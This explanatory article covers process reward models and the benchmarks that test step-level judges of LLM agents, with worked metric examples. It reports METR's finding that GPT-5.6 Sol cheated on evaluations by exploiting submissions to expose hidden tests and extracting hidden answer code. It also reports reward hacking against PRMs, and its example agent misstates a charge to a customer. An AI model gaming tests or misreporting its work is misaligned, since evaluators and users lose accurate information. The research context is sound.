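# Reward models for LLM agents and the benchmarks that test step-level judges

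## Why an agent's individual steps need judging

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, running commands or calling software functions ("tools"), and reading the result of each action before taking the next. An agent is usually graded by how its task ended. A step-level judge is a second model that scores the individual steps along the way. Since 2025, several research groups have built benchmarks of agent records with trusted labels to check whether those scores are right.

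Suppose a customer asks an LLM agent on an airline's help desk to move her Friday flight to Saturday morning for at most 100 dollars extra.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the booking | Friday flight, fare allows changes | +1 |
| 2 | Searches a partner airline for Saturday flights | No results | 0 |
| 3 | Searches the airline's own Saturday flights | 7:40 for 60 dollars extra, 10:15 for 140 dollars extra | +1 |
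| 4 | Changes the booking to the 10:15 flight | Confirmation; the card is 140 dollars lighter | −1 |
| 5 | Tells the customer that the change cost 60 dollars | She thanks the agent and leaves | −1 |

Each row is a step, which is one message or action by the agent plus whatever the environment returned. The request and the five rows together form a trajectory, the full record of one attempt. The model that picks the actions is the policy, and running it to produce a trajectory is a rollout. The last column uses the three labels (effective, neutral, harmful) from *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), in which human annotators labeled 8,509 real agent steps.

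A reward model is a model that scores an agent's behaviour so that the score can guide selection or training. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives the finished trajectory a single score, here presumably a low one. A process reward model (PRM) produces the last column. "Step-level judge" is the wider term, since it also covers a general-purpose model that somebody has merely prompted to grade steps. In the notation of Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPRMBench*, $x$ is the user's instruction, $a_t$ the action at step $t$ and $o_t$ the observation that follows it, so that the history before step $t$ is

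$$h_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

An ORM maps $x$ and all the pairs $(a_1, o_1), \ldots, (a_T, o_T)$ to one number, while a PRM maps $h_t$ and $a_t$ to a number for step $t$ alone.

### One verdict for fifteen steps

Suppose the only feedback on the flight change is "failed". Three of the five steps were reasonable, but the feedback doesn't single out the fourth. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as attempts get longer. On τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the failed attempts that Fan and colleagues collected average 15.8 agent steps and the successful ones 12.6. If each of fifteen steps is either right or wrong, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible patterns, and "failed" rules out only the one with no mistakes.

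The human labels give an idea of what that costs. In the failed τ²-Bench attempts 47.3% of the steps were correct, so a training method that discourages every step of a failed attempt discourages about seven good ones each time. The successful attempts contained 8.0% incorrect steps, roughly one per attempt, and a pass mark rewards that one along with the rest. (The share of wrong steps in failed attempts, 48.0%, overstates the number of separate mistakes, because the annotators also marked down steps that depended on an earlier error.)

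Outcome feedback is still usable, because over enough attempts the actions that tend to precede success will stand out from the others. But this takes a great many attempts, and *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) gives that as a reason to score each turn instead.

The verdict may also be wrong. If the airline's automatic check only looks for a Saturday-morning seat in the database, the attempt in the table passes despite the overcharge and false statement. That agent passed by accident, but others cheat deliberately. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* describes this as the estimated time a human would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any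 public model METR had tested on the same agent set-up. In one task it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR's standard practice is to count those flagged attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours from the same runs, over twenty times as long. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. A scorer that saw only the final test results would have produced the highest figure. A judge that reads the steps at least has the exploit in its input, although METR's post offers no evidence that an automatic judge would have recognised it.

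### Step supervision in mathematics

Researchers first studied step-level feedback for language models in mathematics, where a step is a line of reasoning and no environment responds to it. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Step supervision made little difference to final answers: a model that learned only from final answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and a model that imitated full human solutions got 22.3% wrong. But it reduced errors in the reasoning. Among problems with a correct final answer, raters found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of the first model's solutions and 11.4% of the second's. One solution reached the right number of face masks for two days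 by claiming that "there are 2 days in a day". The faulty-step rates are noisy. The first ranges from 7.9% if both raters had to object to 31.7% if one was enough, and the second from 4.8% to 18.0%.

In the same experiments, however, an ORM trained only on whether final answers were right agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels 77% of the time. Apparently it was easier for the model to recognise bad reasoning than to work out the answer. So in grade-school maths, training on outcomes alone provides a good deal of process supervision. Uesato and colleagues warned against expecting this elsewhere, since in mathematics a wrong step usually spoils the answer, while in other domains bad behaviour may help to produce a highly rated outcome. METR's Sol runs are an example of the second case.

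Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and far more labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 human judgements (positive, neutral or negative) on the steps of 75,000 solutions to problems from the MATH collection of competition problems. They tested reward models by best-of-N, which means sampling N solutions, keeping the one the reward model scores highest, and counting how often its answer is right. With 1,860 samples per problem, the process reward model's choice was right on 78.2% of the test problems, the outcome reward model's on 72.4%, and a majority vote among the answers on 69.6%.

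The two reward models in that comparison had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated it on a small scale, using identical training solutions and their large PRM in place of human labellers. Step supervision again did better, at every amount of data. They attribute this to credit assignment. Most sampled solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so labelling one more solution "wrong" adds little information, whereas a step label shows where the error is. They attribute the near-tie in the earlier work to its small number of step labels. They left open whether any of these findings would hold outside mathematics.

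Human labels at this scale are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an automatic estimate. To label a step, a second model completes the solution from that point N times, and the label is the share of completions that arrive at the known answer $a^*$:

$$y_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*].$$

A cruder version, which was the one used for training (with N = 8), counts a step as good if any completion reaches the correct answer. In both versions, "good" means promising rather than correct. A wrong step passes if a later line repairs it, and a sound step fails if the completing model is too weak to continue. The labels were still useful. Reinforcement learning with the resulting PRM raised Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. An ORM in the same role reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so judging individual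 steps accounts for about two points of the gain on each benchmark.

By then there were several PRMs, but none had been tested directly. The usual evidence for a PRM was a better best-of-N score. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) objected that this score depends heavily on the model that writes the solutions and gives little insight into how well the PRM judges steps. Its benchmark has 3,400 solutions in which experts with doctoral-level training marked the first error, if there was one. They marked only the first because the correctness of later steps becomes debatable. For example, valid algebra on a wrong value of $x$ is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The open-source PRMs of the time did worse on the benchmark than general language models simply prompted to criticise the solution.

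The labels also showed that a correct answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning on harder problems. On GSM8K, only 3.5% of the solutions with a correct answer contained a faulty step, as Uesato and colleagues' work would suggest. The share was 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sources. The solutions come from open models of 2024, and stronger models may make fewer such errors, but the share rose with difficulty for every model in the set.

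*PRMBench* (2025) followed, and divided what a PRM should detect more finely, under the headings of simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. According to Fan and colleagues, it covers 6,200 cases and 83,000 steps, without human annotation. ProcessBench is still in use. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports results on it, including a very low score for a PRM trained on automatically guessed labels.

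### What changes when a step is an action

Fan and colleagues argue for checking agents step by step mainly because some actions have side effects that can't be reversed. The agent in the table has charged a credit card. It might be able to cancel the booking for a fee, but an email sent to the wrong person can't be unsent. In mathematics, a judge can wait until the end because a mistake found then can still be corrected.

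The agent also has to act before it can know what its action will do. In a proof, each next line follows from what is already written, so a search program can generate many continuations and compare them. Choudhury points out that listing future states is impractical for agents, because the environment's response is unknown in advance and may vary from one try to the next. A judge that grades a finished trajectory, as in AgentProcessBench, can read $o_t$ and everything after it, but a judge that advises the agent on its next move has to score $a_t$ from $h_t$ alone.

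Agents take some steps only to learn things that the environment alone can tell them. The partner-airline search in step 2 found nothing but was sensible to try, and a judge that penalizes it will teach an agent not to look. Fan and colleagues therefore use a neutral label for such steps, which also covers harmless redundancy and failures outside the agent's control, such as a dead link at a valid address. Repeating the same search four times unchanged would be an error under their rules.

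A step can also be wrong because it breaks a requirement that people set. The 10:15 flight is wrong only because this customer set a limit of 100 dollars, and on another day it might be wrong because the airline does not allow changes to that type of ticket. In one AgentProcessBench trajectory, an agent accepts a user's claim without calling the tool that would have verified it. To notice this, a judge has to know what the agent should have checked, and that information is not in anything the agent wrote.

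Finally, an agent can complete a task well in several ways. It could read the fare rules first or search for flights first, and it could offer both flights to the customer or pick the cheaper one itself. When Li and colleagues compared agents' actions with a reference solution, they had to verify mismatches before calling them errors, because a departure from the reference is not necessarily a mistake.

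*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a paper of August 2026, sums up the difficulty by saying that for agents *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026)

 has no clear-cut standard of correctness for a single action, as there is in mathematics, and that one must estimate it from the eventual outcome. The paper's own remedy is to do without a learned judge and run programmatic checks that follow from each operation's declared types. Such checks are exact as far as they go. In the flight example they would not go far enough, because the call that booked the 10:15 flight was perfectly well formed.

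### Two uses, and a test before either

People want step scores for selection and for training. In selection, the policy proposes several actions or completes several attempts, and the system keeps the one the judge scores highest. In training, the scores become rewards, and the policy learns to produce steps that score highly.

A bad judge does damage both when it chooses an agent's actions and when its scores are used to train the agent. When choosing, it can pick a 140-dollar booking over a 60-dollar one, and the charge goes through. In training, the error compounds because the policy adapts to it. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that process reward models (PRMs) learn from imperfect labels, and that a policy that optimises their scores directly can exploit their systematic flaws. This is reward hacking, where the score rises but the work doesn't improve. Choudhury observed it in a text-based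 household game, where an agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70% late in training while the PRM's scores kept rising.

The success rate of the whole system is a poor way to find a judge's faults, because it mixes the judge's errors with the policy's and is available only after training or after the agent has acted. A benchmark gives every judge the same steps and compares the scores with labels that people have verified. A judge that does well in mathematics may still do poorly on agent steps. Li and colleagues had models pick the better of two tool calls, a task where guessing would give 50%. Many of the open-source language models and of the PRMs built for maths or web navigation struggled to get above 55%.

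## How a step-level benchmark is built

A judge's score on a benchmark is its rate of agreement with a set of reference labels. Researchers produce those labels by choosing tasks, running agents on them, deciding what makes a step good, finding people or models to apply that definition, and checking the labels. This section follows AgentProcessBench, the source of the three labels in the flight example, because Fan and colleagues describe each stage and later tested two of their own decisions.

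### Tasks and trajectories

Fan and colleagues took fifty tasks from each of four benchmarks, BFCL, τ²-Bench, HotpotQA and GAIA, which check whether a task ended in success but don't label single steps. To avoid near-duplicates, they turned the task descriptions into vectors with a text-embedding model and selected tasks whose vectors were far apart. BFCL and τ²-Bench come with tools for the agent. Fan and colleagues supplied a search tool for HotpotQA and web and file tools for GAIA.

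| Source | What the agent does | Successful attempts (of 250) | Average steps when it fails / succeeds | Wrong steps in failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answers questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles | 161 | 5.2 / 2.7 | 64.6% |
| GAIA | Researches harder questions using web search, a browser and local files | 83 | 7.8 / 4.0 | 62.6% |
| BFCL | Carries out requests over several turns by calling functions | 102 | 9.6 / 11.5 | 31.9% |
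| τ²-Bench | Serves a customer while following company rules | 126 | 15.8 / 12.6 | 48.0% |

Five models then attempted every task: two open Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Fan and colleagues kept all 1,000 trajectories, so researchers can compare how five agents of very different ability handled the same request. Trajectories from a single agent would mostly test how well a judge recognizes that agent's typical behavior. However, the strongest of the five came out in August 2025, and newer agents may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

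Successful HotpotQA attempts average fewer than three steps, which leaves little process to judge. BFCL and τ²-Bench supply half the tasks but about 70% of all the steps, estimated by multiplying attempts by average length. Overall step accuracy pools the steps, so it mostly reflects how well a judge handles function calls and customer service.

### Three labels and a rule for what follows an error

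Each label covers one message from the agent, including any tool call it contains. Replies from the user and the tools serve only as evidence for the label.

- **+1, correct and effective.** The step is factually correct and clearly advances the task. The agent may call a tool correctly or read its output correctly, add a valid constraint, decision or piece of information that reduces uncertainty, or notice an earlier error and act to correct it.
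- **0, neutral or exploratory.** The step is reasonable but has little or no effect on progress. Examples are a failure that the agent could not have avoided, a restatement or partial plan with no new insight, and an action whose result is ambiguous without being clearly good or bad.
- **−1, incorrect or harmful.** The step is factually wrong or counterproductive. The agent may misread a tool's output, invent evidence, break a policy, repeat a failed action without really changing its approach, or introduce a false statement that takes the attempt off course.

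The neutral label lets annotators record reasonable exploration without rewarding or punishing it. Neutral steps are uncommon, making up 2.6% to 10.2% of steps, depending on the source and whether the attempt succeeded.

Real trajectories also contain steps that the definitions don't settle. Fan and colleagues cover these with conventions in the labelling instructions they give to the judges under test. An opening greeting gets +1, as does a step that carries out a user's specific request, even if the request leads away from the original goal. A false statement can get 0 if nothing later depends on it. Any breach of the rules in the agent's own instructions gets −1, except for some harmless formatting breaches.

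The instructions also tell judges to avoid hindsight and rate each step on what the agent could have known at the time. In the flight example, the search of the partner airline stays neutral even though it found nothing. This rule is hard to apply consistently to neutral steps because, as Fan and colleagues observe, the value of an extra search or a restated plan often becomes clear only from what the agent does with it afterwards.

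A benchmark that labels steps after a mistake needs a rule for how to label them. ProcessBench, the mathematics benchmark, marks only the first error, so it doesn't need one. Fan and colleagues wanted a label on every step, so they adopted an error-propagation rule. Once a step is wrong, every later step that depends on it is also labeled −1 until the agent explicitly corrects the error or moves to an unrelated subtask.

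Suppose the airline's agent books the 140-dollar flight and then emails the itinerary. The email is accurate and goes to the right address, but it gets −1 because it confirms a booking that should not exist. If the customer then asks about baggage limits and the agent looks them up correctly, that step gets +1 because the answer doesn't depend on the booking. If the agent later notices the overcharge and switches her to the 7:40 flight, the correction gets +1, and the steps that build on it are no longer marked down for the original mistake.

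The rule settles cases that annotators would otherwise argue over, and it stops a training method from rewarding competent steps toward the wrong goal. But it also makes −1 ambiguous, because the label no longer distinguishes the step that caused the error from the later steps affected by it. The share of wrong steps in an attempt now depends on how long the agent continues after its mistake. For example, the smallest Qwen3 model succeeded least often of the five, yet had a relatively high share of correct steps because it tended to give up early on hard tasks. First-error accuracy, explained in the next section, is partly a response to this.

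Fan and colleagues also tested whether the error-propagation rule makes a judge's labels more useful. Three judges helped choose the best of eight attempts at GAIA questions, first using the rule and then rating each step independently. Without the rule, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 50.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2 in "thinking" mode, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, but rose from 49.1% to 52.8% with DeepSeek-V3.2 in its ordinary mode. Fan and colleagues conclude that propagation helps if the judge is good enough to follow an error through its consequences. That is plausible, but the test was small. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 53, which suggests that dropping the rule lost seven questions with the first judge, lost three with the second and gained two with the third. Most of the evidence for the rule's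 practical value therefore comes from DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode.

### Annotators and the models that helped them

The annotators had at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models, and they had to pass a test and complete a tutorial before starting. Two annotators labelled each trajectory independently. They agreed on 89.1% of the steps and settled the rest by discussion.

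Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since most steps are either plainly right or plainly wrong and two people who often say "right" will often coincide. Cohen's κ corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement one would expect from two people who used each label as often as these annotators did but assigned the labels at random, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

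The reported κ of 0.767 means that agreement between annotators was roughly three quarters of the way from chance to perfect, and it implies a chance agreement $p_e$ of about 0.53. That is a respectable result for a task that requires this much judgement. However, κ summarizes agreement over all steps, and so few steps are neutral that it could stay high even if annotators often disagreed about those.

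In pilot studies, the annotators found GAIA and τ²-Bench tiring and often disagreed, so Fan and colleagues gave them the official solution to each task and step labels written by three language models: DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The annotators were told to verify every step themselves, but these aids still create a risk of anchoring, the tendency of people who have seen a proposed answer to settle near it.

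Fan and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that anchoring was limited. The final labels match each of the three models' labels on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, so the annotators often overruled each model. A separate group of annotators also relabelled 100 randomly chosen trajectories without seeing the model-written labels, and matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps. Since this isn't far below 89.1%, they conclude that the references mainly made the work easier and introduced little systematic bias.

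The second comparison is weaker than it looks. Two people who see the same hints will agree more often than two who don't, whether the hints point them to the same real error or lead them into the same mistake, so the five-point gap could have either explanation. The figures also measure different things, because 89.1% is the agreement between two individuals, while 84.06% is the agreement of a new group with labels that had already been discussed. A more direct check would test whether the original annotators agreed with the reference models more often than the unaided group did on those 100 trajectories.

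If the labels do lean towards the reference models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 have an advantage, because both are also among the 20 judges the benchmark tests. But Gemini 3 Flash, which supplied no references, had the highest step accuracy, so any advantage was too small to put either of them on top. The 84.06% is also the closest thing the benchmark has to a score for people working without model help, and a judge that approaches it is reaching the range where careful humans disagree.

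### Choosing between two actions

Li and colleagues needed no absolute standard for ToolPRMBench. In each of its test cases the judge receives the history $h_t$, a description of the available tools $m_t$ and two candidate actions, and has to pick the better one. With $a_t^+$ for the correct action and $a_t^-$ for the incorrect one, a case is the tuple

$$(h_t, a_t^+, a_t^-, m_t).$$

In one case, a user has an agent find all files with "test" in their names and then asks it to copy the images and text files to a folder called backup_tests. One candidate action copies them directly by file path, and the other first changes to a different directory. The second is correct because the copy tool accepts only files and folders in the current directory, although the first looks more efficient. Both actions show that the agent understood the request, so a judge needs to read the tool's description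 to tell which one will work.

The cases come from four tool-use benchmarks (GTA, ToolTalk, BFCL and ToolSandbox), which supply either a reference solution or a list of milestones the agent must reach. Li and colleagues obtained the wrong actions in two ways.

In offline sampling, the agent follows the reference solution up to step $t$. A policy $\pi$ then proposes its own next action,

$$\tilde{a}_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t^*),$$

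where $h_t^*$ is the reference history. A rule compares the tool name and main arguments with those of the reference action. If the two are equivalent, the researchers discard the step, and if not, the proposal becomes $a_t^-$ and the reference action $a_t^+$. Nobody executes the proposal, and the next test begins again from the reference history. For the flight change, this would mean giving a policy the first three steps and asking for the fourth. If it proposes the 10:15 flight, the result is a pair of bookings, one for 60 dollars and one for 140.

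This isolates a single mistake, but the history before it is always correct. A real agent may reach step 12 after making mistakes at steps 4 and 9. For interactive sources such as BFCL and ToolSandbox, Li and colleagues therefore also used online sampling, in which the policy runs the whole task freely and only failed attempts are kept. A language model then compares each failed attempt with the reference solution or milestones, finds the first incorrect step, and writes the correct action. The history before that step comes from the agent's own run. For ToolSandbox, incorrect steps include using the wrong tool or parameters, giving the user a wrong reply, and skipping a milestone or reaching it out of order.

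Either method can produce a bad pair. The reference solution may be only one of several good ones, and the annotating model may pick the wrong step or propose a poor correction. Li and colleagues therefore asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 whether $a_t^+$ was strictly better than $a_t^-$. They kept a pair if all three answers were yes, discarded it if all three were no, and had people check some of the pairs with split answers. On 100 random pairs from the verified set, human judgements agreed with the labels 96% of the time. For a sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 90% to 98%.

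Li and colleagues report 984 pairs in the main text of their paper and 987 in an appendix. According to the appendix, they used 542 pairs to train their own judges, which leaves 445 for testing.

Using models as verifiers is cheap, but it means that GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are also tested as judges on pairs they helped to select. On the pairs from BFCL, GPT-5 picked the correct action only 44.1% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 45.9%, no better than chance, even though one would expect their role in the selection to raise their scores. The difference between the two tasks may explain part of this, since the verifiers had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, which encourages agreement, while the judges had to choose between two actions. Many of the BFCL labels may also be doubtful.

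A small judge that Li and colleagues trained partly on other BFCL pairs reached 86.4% on the same source, so the labels there follow some learnable pattern. But a trained judge might learn to recognize which model wrote an action rather than whether the action is correct, because in online sampling the annotating model writes the right action and the policy writes the wrong one. The 96% figure covers all four sources together, so it can't rule this out for one of them.

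### Computer-use agents

AgentProcessBench covers only text. Computer-use agents look at screenshots and click, type or scroll, and a judge must tell from an image whether a click landed on the right button. Three benchmarks provide step labels for this setting and differ in which steps they cover.

*CUARewardBench* (2025), by the Youtu-Agent Team, uses existing trajectories from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks in programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. Seven agent models, with success rates from 25.9% to 50.8%, produced the trajectories. The team removed tasks that none or nearly all of the agents could do. It also removed attempts of 25 steps or more, which would have cost too much to annotate. This left 272 trajectories, about half of them successful.

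Their definition of a good step refers to the final result. Let $S$ be the event that the attempt succeeds, $o_{t-1}$ the screen before action $a_t$ and $o_t$ the screen after it. The action is correct if

$$p(S \mid o_t, a_t) > p(S \mid o_{t-1}),$$

incorrect if the probability falls, and redundant if it stays the same. The team largely left redundant actions out, because they do less harm than wrong ones and annotators found them much harder to identify reliably.

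They also labelled only "key" actions. A key good action greatly raises the chance of success, and the agent was unlikely to choose it. A key bad action looks reasonable but greatly lowers the chance of success. They labelled 182 good and 164 bad actions, a little over one per trajectory. Some of the bad actions come from successful attempts and some of the good ones from failed attempts, so a judge that only infers how the attempt ended will get those wrong. The benchmark therefore tests judges on the actions that matter most, but it can't show how often they would wrongly flag the ordinary clicks in between.

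In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) built OS-Critic Bench from 738 proposed actions that no agent carried out. They took tasks and screenshots from existing datasets for phones, websites and desktops, and had one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, propose an action for each. Human experts then decided whether the action would advance the task. The experts could accept an action that differed from the recorded solution, so a judge is not marked wrong for approving a valid alternative, as it would be under automatic matching. Because a single 7-billion-parameter model proposed every action, the benchmark contains only the kinds of mistake that this model makes.

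Wu and colleagues also trained a judge, OS-Oracle-7B, which has an advantage on OS-Critic Bench. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that the benchmark comes from held-out portions of the same data sources that trained OS-Oracle. That paper's own judge, which had not trained on those sources, did worse than OS-Oracle overall but better on the web portion, with 65.6% accuracy against 62.2%. Held-out data prevents a judge from memorising the answers, but familiar apps and screen layouts still help it.

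*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CUAStepBench, which contains 5,634 executed steps from 278 attempts in 177 applications. Human annotators gave every step a binary label and judged whether each attempt succeeded. About a third of the attempts come from Android phones, and the rest from Windows, Ubuntu, macOS and the web.

Wan and colleagues deliberately kept hard cases. They first ran their own judging system over a pool of candidate attempts. The system gives each attempt one score for how convincing the evidence of success is and another for how convincing the evidence of failure is, and they kept the attempts where both scores were low. They then removed attempts whose errors repeated ones already in the set. A benchmark full of obvious cases would not separate good judges from mediocre ones, but selecting hard cases means that a score on CUAStepBench does not estimate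 how well a judge would do on everyday work. The filter also removes the cases in which Wan and colleagues' system was confident and wrong. Other judges may have handled some of those correctly, but their scores do not reflect it.

The same annotator checked every label twice. Codex, a coding agent running GPT-5.5, then reviewed the labels and flagged 51 as suspicious. Two annotators checked these, corrected 12 and discarded 7 cases they could not agree on. This kind of audit finds only mistakes that Codex doesn't also make. Codex is also one of the judges the benchmark tests, so the corrections can only have moved labels towards its judgments. With 12 changes, the effect is small.

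To see how hard the cases are for people, Wan and colleagues had an outside expert judge all 278 attempts from the same instructions, screenshots and actions that the judges receive. The expert agreed with the final verdicts 80.9% of the time. That figure is for whole attempts, and people may do better or worse on single steps.

### Which question each design can answer

| Benchmark | What the judge assesses | Was the action executed? | Reference label | Who supplied it |
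|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentProcessBench | Every step of an attempt | Yes | +1, 0 or −1 | People, with model references |
| ToolPRMBench | Two candidates for one step | Offline: only the correct one. Online: only the wrong one | The better action | Reference solutions and models, with human checks |
| *CUARewardBench* | Selected key actions | Yes | Good or bad | People |
| OS-Critic Bench | One proposed action | No | Right or wrong | People |
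| CUAStepBench | Every step of an attempt | Yes | Right or wrong | People, with a model audit |

A pair tests whether a judge can rank two actions. Suppose a judge scores the 60-dollar booking 0.9 and the 140-dollar booking 0.8. It passes the pair test, but if the system lets an agent proceed whenever the score exceeds 0.5, the same judge approves the overcharge. Absolute labels can reveal this leniency, a judge's tendency to accept wrong steps as good, but pairs can't, because a judge that scores everything too high can still put the two actions in the right order.

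Wu and colleagues give another reason to prefer absolute labels, which is that a judge comparing two actions must choose one even when neither would work, and this happens often on a screen full of buttons. However, absolute labels require everyone to apply the same standard for what counts as a mistake, including in hard cases such as harmless detours. If the judge will only be used to pick the best of several proposed next steps, comparing pairs is closer to its actual task.

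How a judge will be used also determines whether it should see the result of an action. OS-Critic Bench tests judges that advise before the agent clicks, and its reference labels are human experts' predictions because the clicks were never carried out. AgentProcessBench uses finished attempts, where an error message two steps later may reveal the correct label, so a high score there is weak evidence that a judge can prevent mistakes.

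The Youtu-Agent Team tested judges on the same labelled actions with two prompts, one containing the attempt only up to the action being judged and the other containing the whole attempt. It found that judges were more lenient with the first prompt, which it attributes to some bad actions looking reasonable until their effects appear. GLM-4.5V, the strongest model in the test, caught 44.5% of the bad actions with the partial attempt and 67.7% with the full one. But GUI-OWL-7B's rate fell from 59.1% to 26.2%. The two prompts also differed in their wording and in what else they asked for, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of seeing later steps.

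Two judges who see the same record can label a step differently if they define a good step differently. When the agent searches the partner airline and finds no seats, it loses one possible way of helping the customer. Read literally, the formula in *CUARewardBench* makes this search incorrect, because success is now slightly less likely. But the paper explains the formula by describing an incorrect step as one that takes extra work to undo, and by that description the search would not be incorrect, because there is nothing to undo. In practice the benchmark leaves out such minor steps. The search is neutral under AgentProcessBench's definition and correct under CUAStepBench's, because Wan and colleagues count a step as wrong only if it harms the final result or a later step uses its faulty output.

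A definition based on the chance of success also depends on which agent is acting. A strong agent can close a wrong menu and continue, while a weak one may never recover, so the same click reduces their chances by different amounts. The annotators of *CUARewardBench* had to estimate this reduction by judgement. Labels estimated from repeated completions, as in Math-Shepherd, also depend on the model that generates the completions.

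Task success may also not capture everything people want from an agent. If the agent cancels a ticket without confirming the customer's identity, and she is who she claims to be, skipping the check hasn't made a good result less likely. AgentProcessBench's annotators would still mark the step −1 if the airline's rules required the check. Under CUAStepBench's definition, the step could pass as correct because it didn't harm the outcome and no later step relied on anything false.

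## How a judge is scored, and how to read the score

Researchers measure a judge's agreement with the reference labels in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which of two judges scores higher. An example is another request to the airline's agent, in which the customer asks what a Saturday flight would cost.

| Step | What the agent does | Reference | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
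| 1 | Looks up the booking | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | Searches a partner airline and finds nothing | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | Searches the airline's own flights, but enters Sunday's date | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | Quotes the Sunday price | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 5 | Notices the wrong date and searches again for Saturday | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 6 | Quotes the Saturday price | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Step accuracy is the share of steps on which the judge's label equals the reference label. Write $y_{i,t}$ for the reference label of step $t$ in attempt $i$, $\hat{y}_{i,t}$ for the judge's label, $T_i$ for the number of steps in the attempt and $N$ for the number of attempts. Then

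$$\text{StepAcc} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{i,t} = y_{i,t}]}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i}.$$

Judge A is wrong about steps 2 and 3 and judge B about steps 4 and 5, so both score 4/6.

First-error accuracy looks only at where the trouble starts. Let $f_i$ be the position of the first step that the reference marks −1, or "none" if there isn't one, and let $\hat{f}_i$ be the same for the judge:

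$$\text{FirstErrAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{f}_i = f_i].$$

B puts the first error at step 3 and gets the point. A puts it at step 4 and gets nothing.

The remaining measures treat the judge as an alarm for wrong steps, with 0 and +1 both counting as sound. Let TP be the number of wrong steps the judge flags, FN the wrong steps it misses, FP the sound steps it flags and TN the sound steps it accepts. Precision is the share of flags that are right, recall is the share of wrong steps that get a flag, and F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

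$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Balanced accuracy averages the judge's success on wrong steps and its success on sound ones, however many there are of each:

$$\text{BalAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right).$$

A and B each flag one of the two wrong steps and raise no false alarms, so both have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5, an F1 of 0.67 and a balanced accuracy of 0.75. Only first-error accuracy separates them, because B raises its flag when the agent enters the wrong date and A does so only after the customer has heard the wrong price. First-error accuracy is the measure that matters for a system meant to stop an agent before a mistake spreads.

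But first-error accuracy ignores everything after the first error. Suppose a judge C labels steps 1 and 2 correctly and then marks all four remaining steps −1. It finds the first error and gets 4/6 on steps, 0.67 on F1 and 0.75 on balanced accuracy, so it ties with B on all these summary scores. Yet C would penalize the agent for correcting its mistake. The difference between the judges is visible only when precision and recall are reported separately, because B has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, while C has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

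The ranking of real judges also depends on the measure. On the BFCL portion of AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash without thinking labelled 77.6% of the steps correctly, compared with 71.6% for GPT-5.2-Chat. But GPT-5.2-Chat found the first error in 58.0% of the attempts, compared with 40.8% for Gemini. Across all 20 judges the two measures correlate at 0.90, so either will separate a strong model from a weak one, but the choice of measure matters more when comparing two good models.

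Benchmarks made of pairs, such as ToolPRMBench, need another measure. Over $M$ pairs, pairwise accuracy is the share in which the judge prefers the correct action:

$$\text{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[a_j^+ \succ a_j^-].$$

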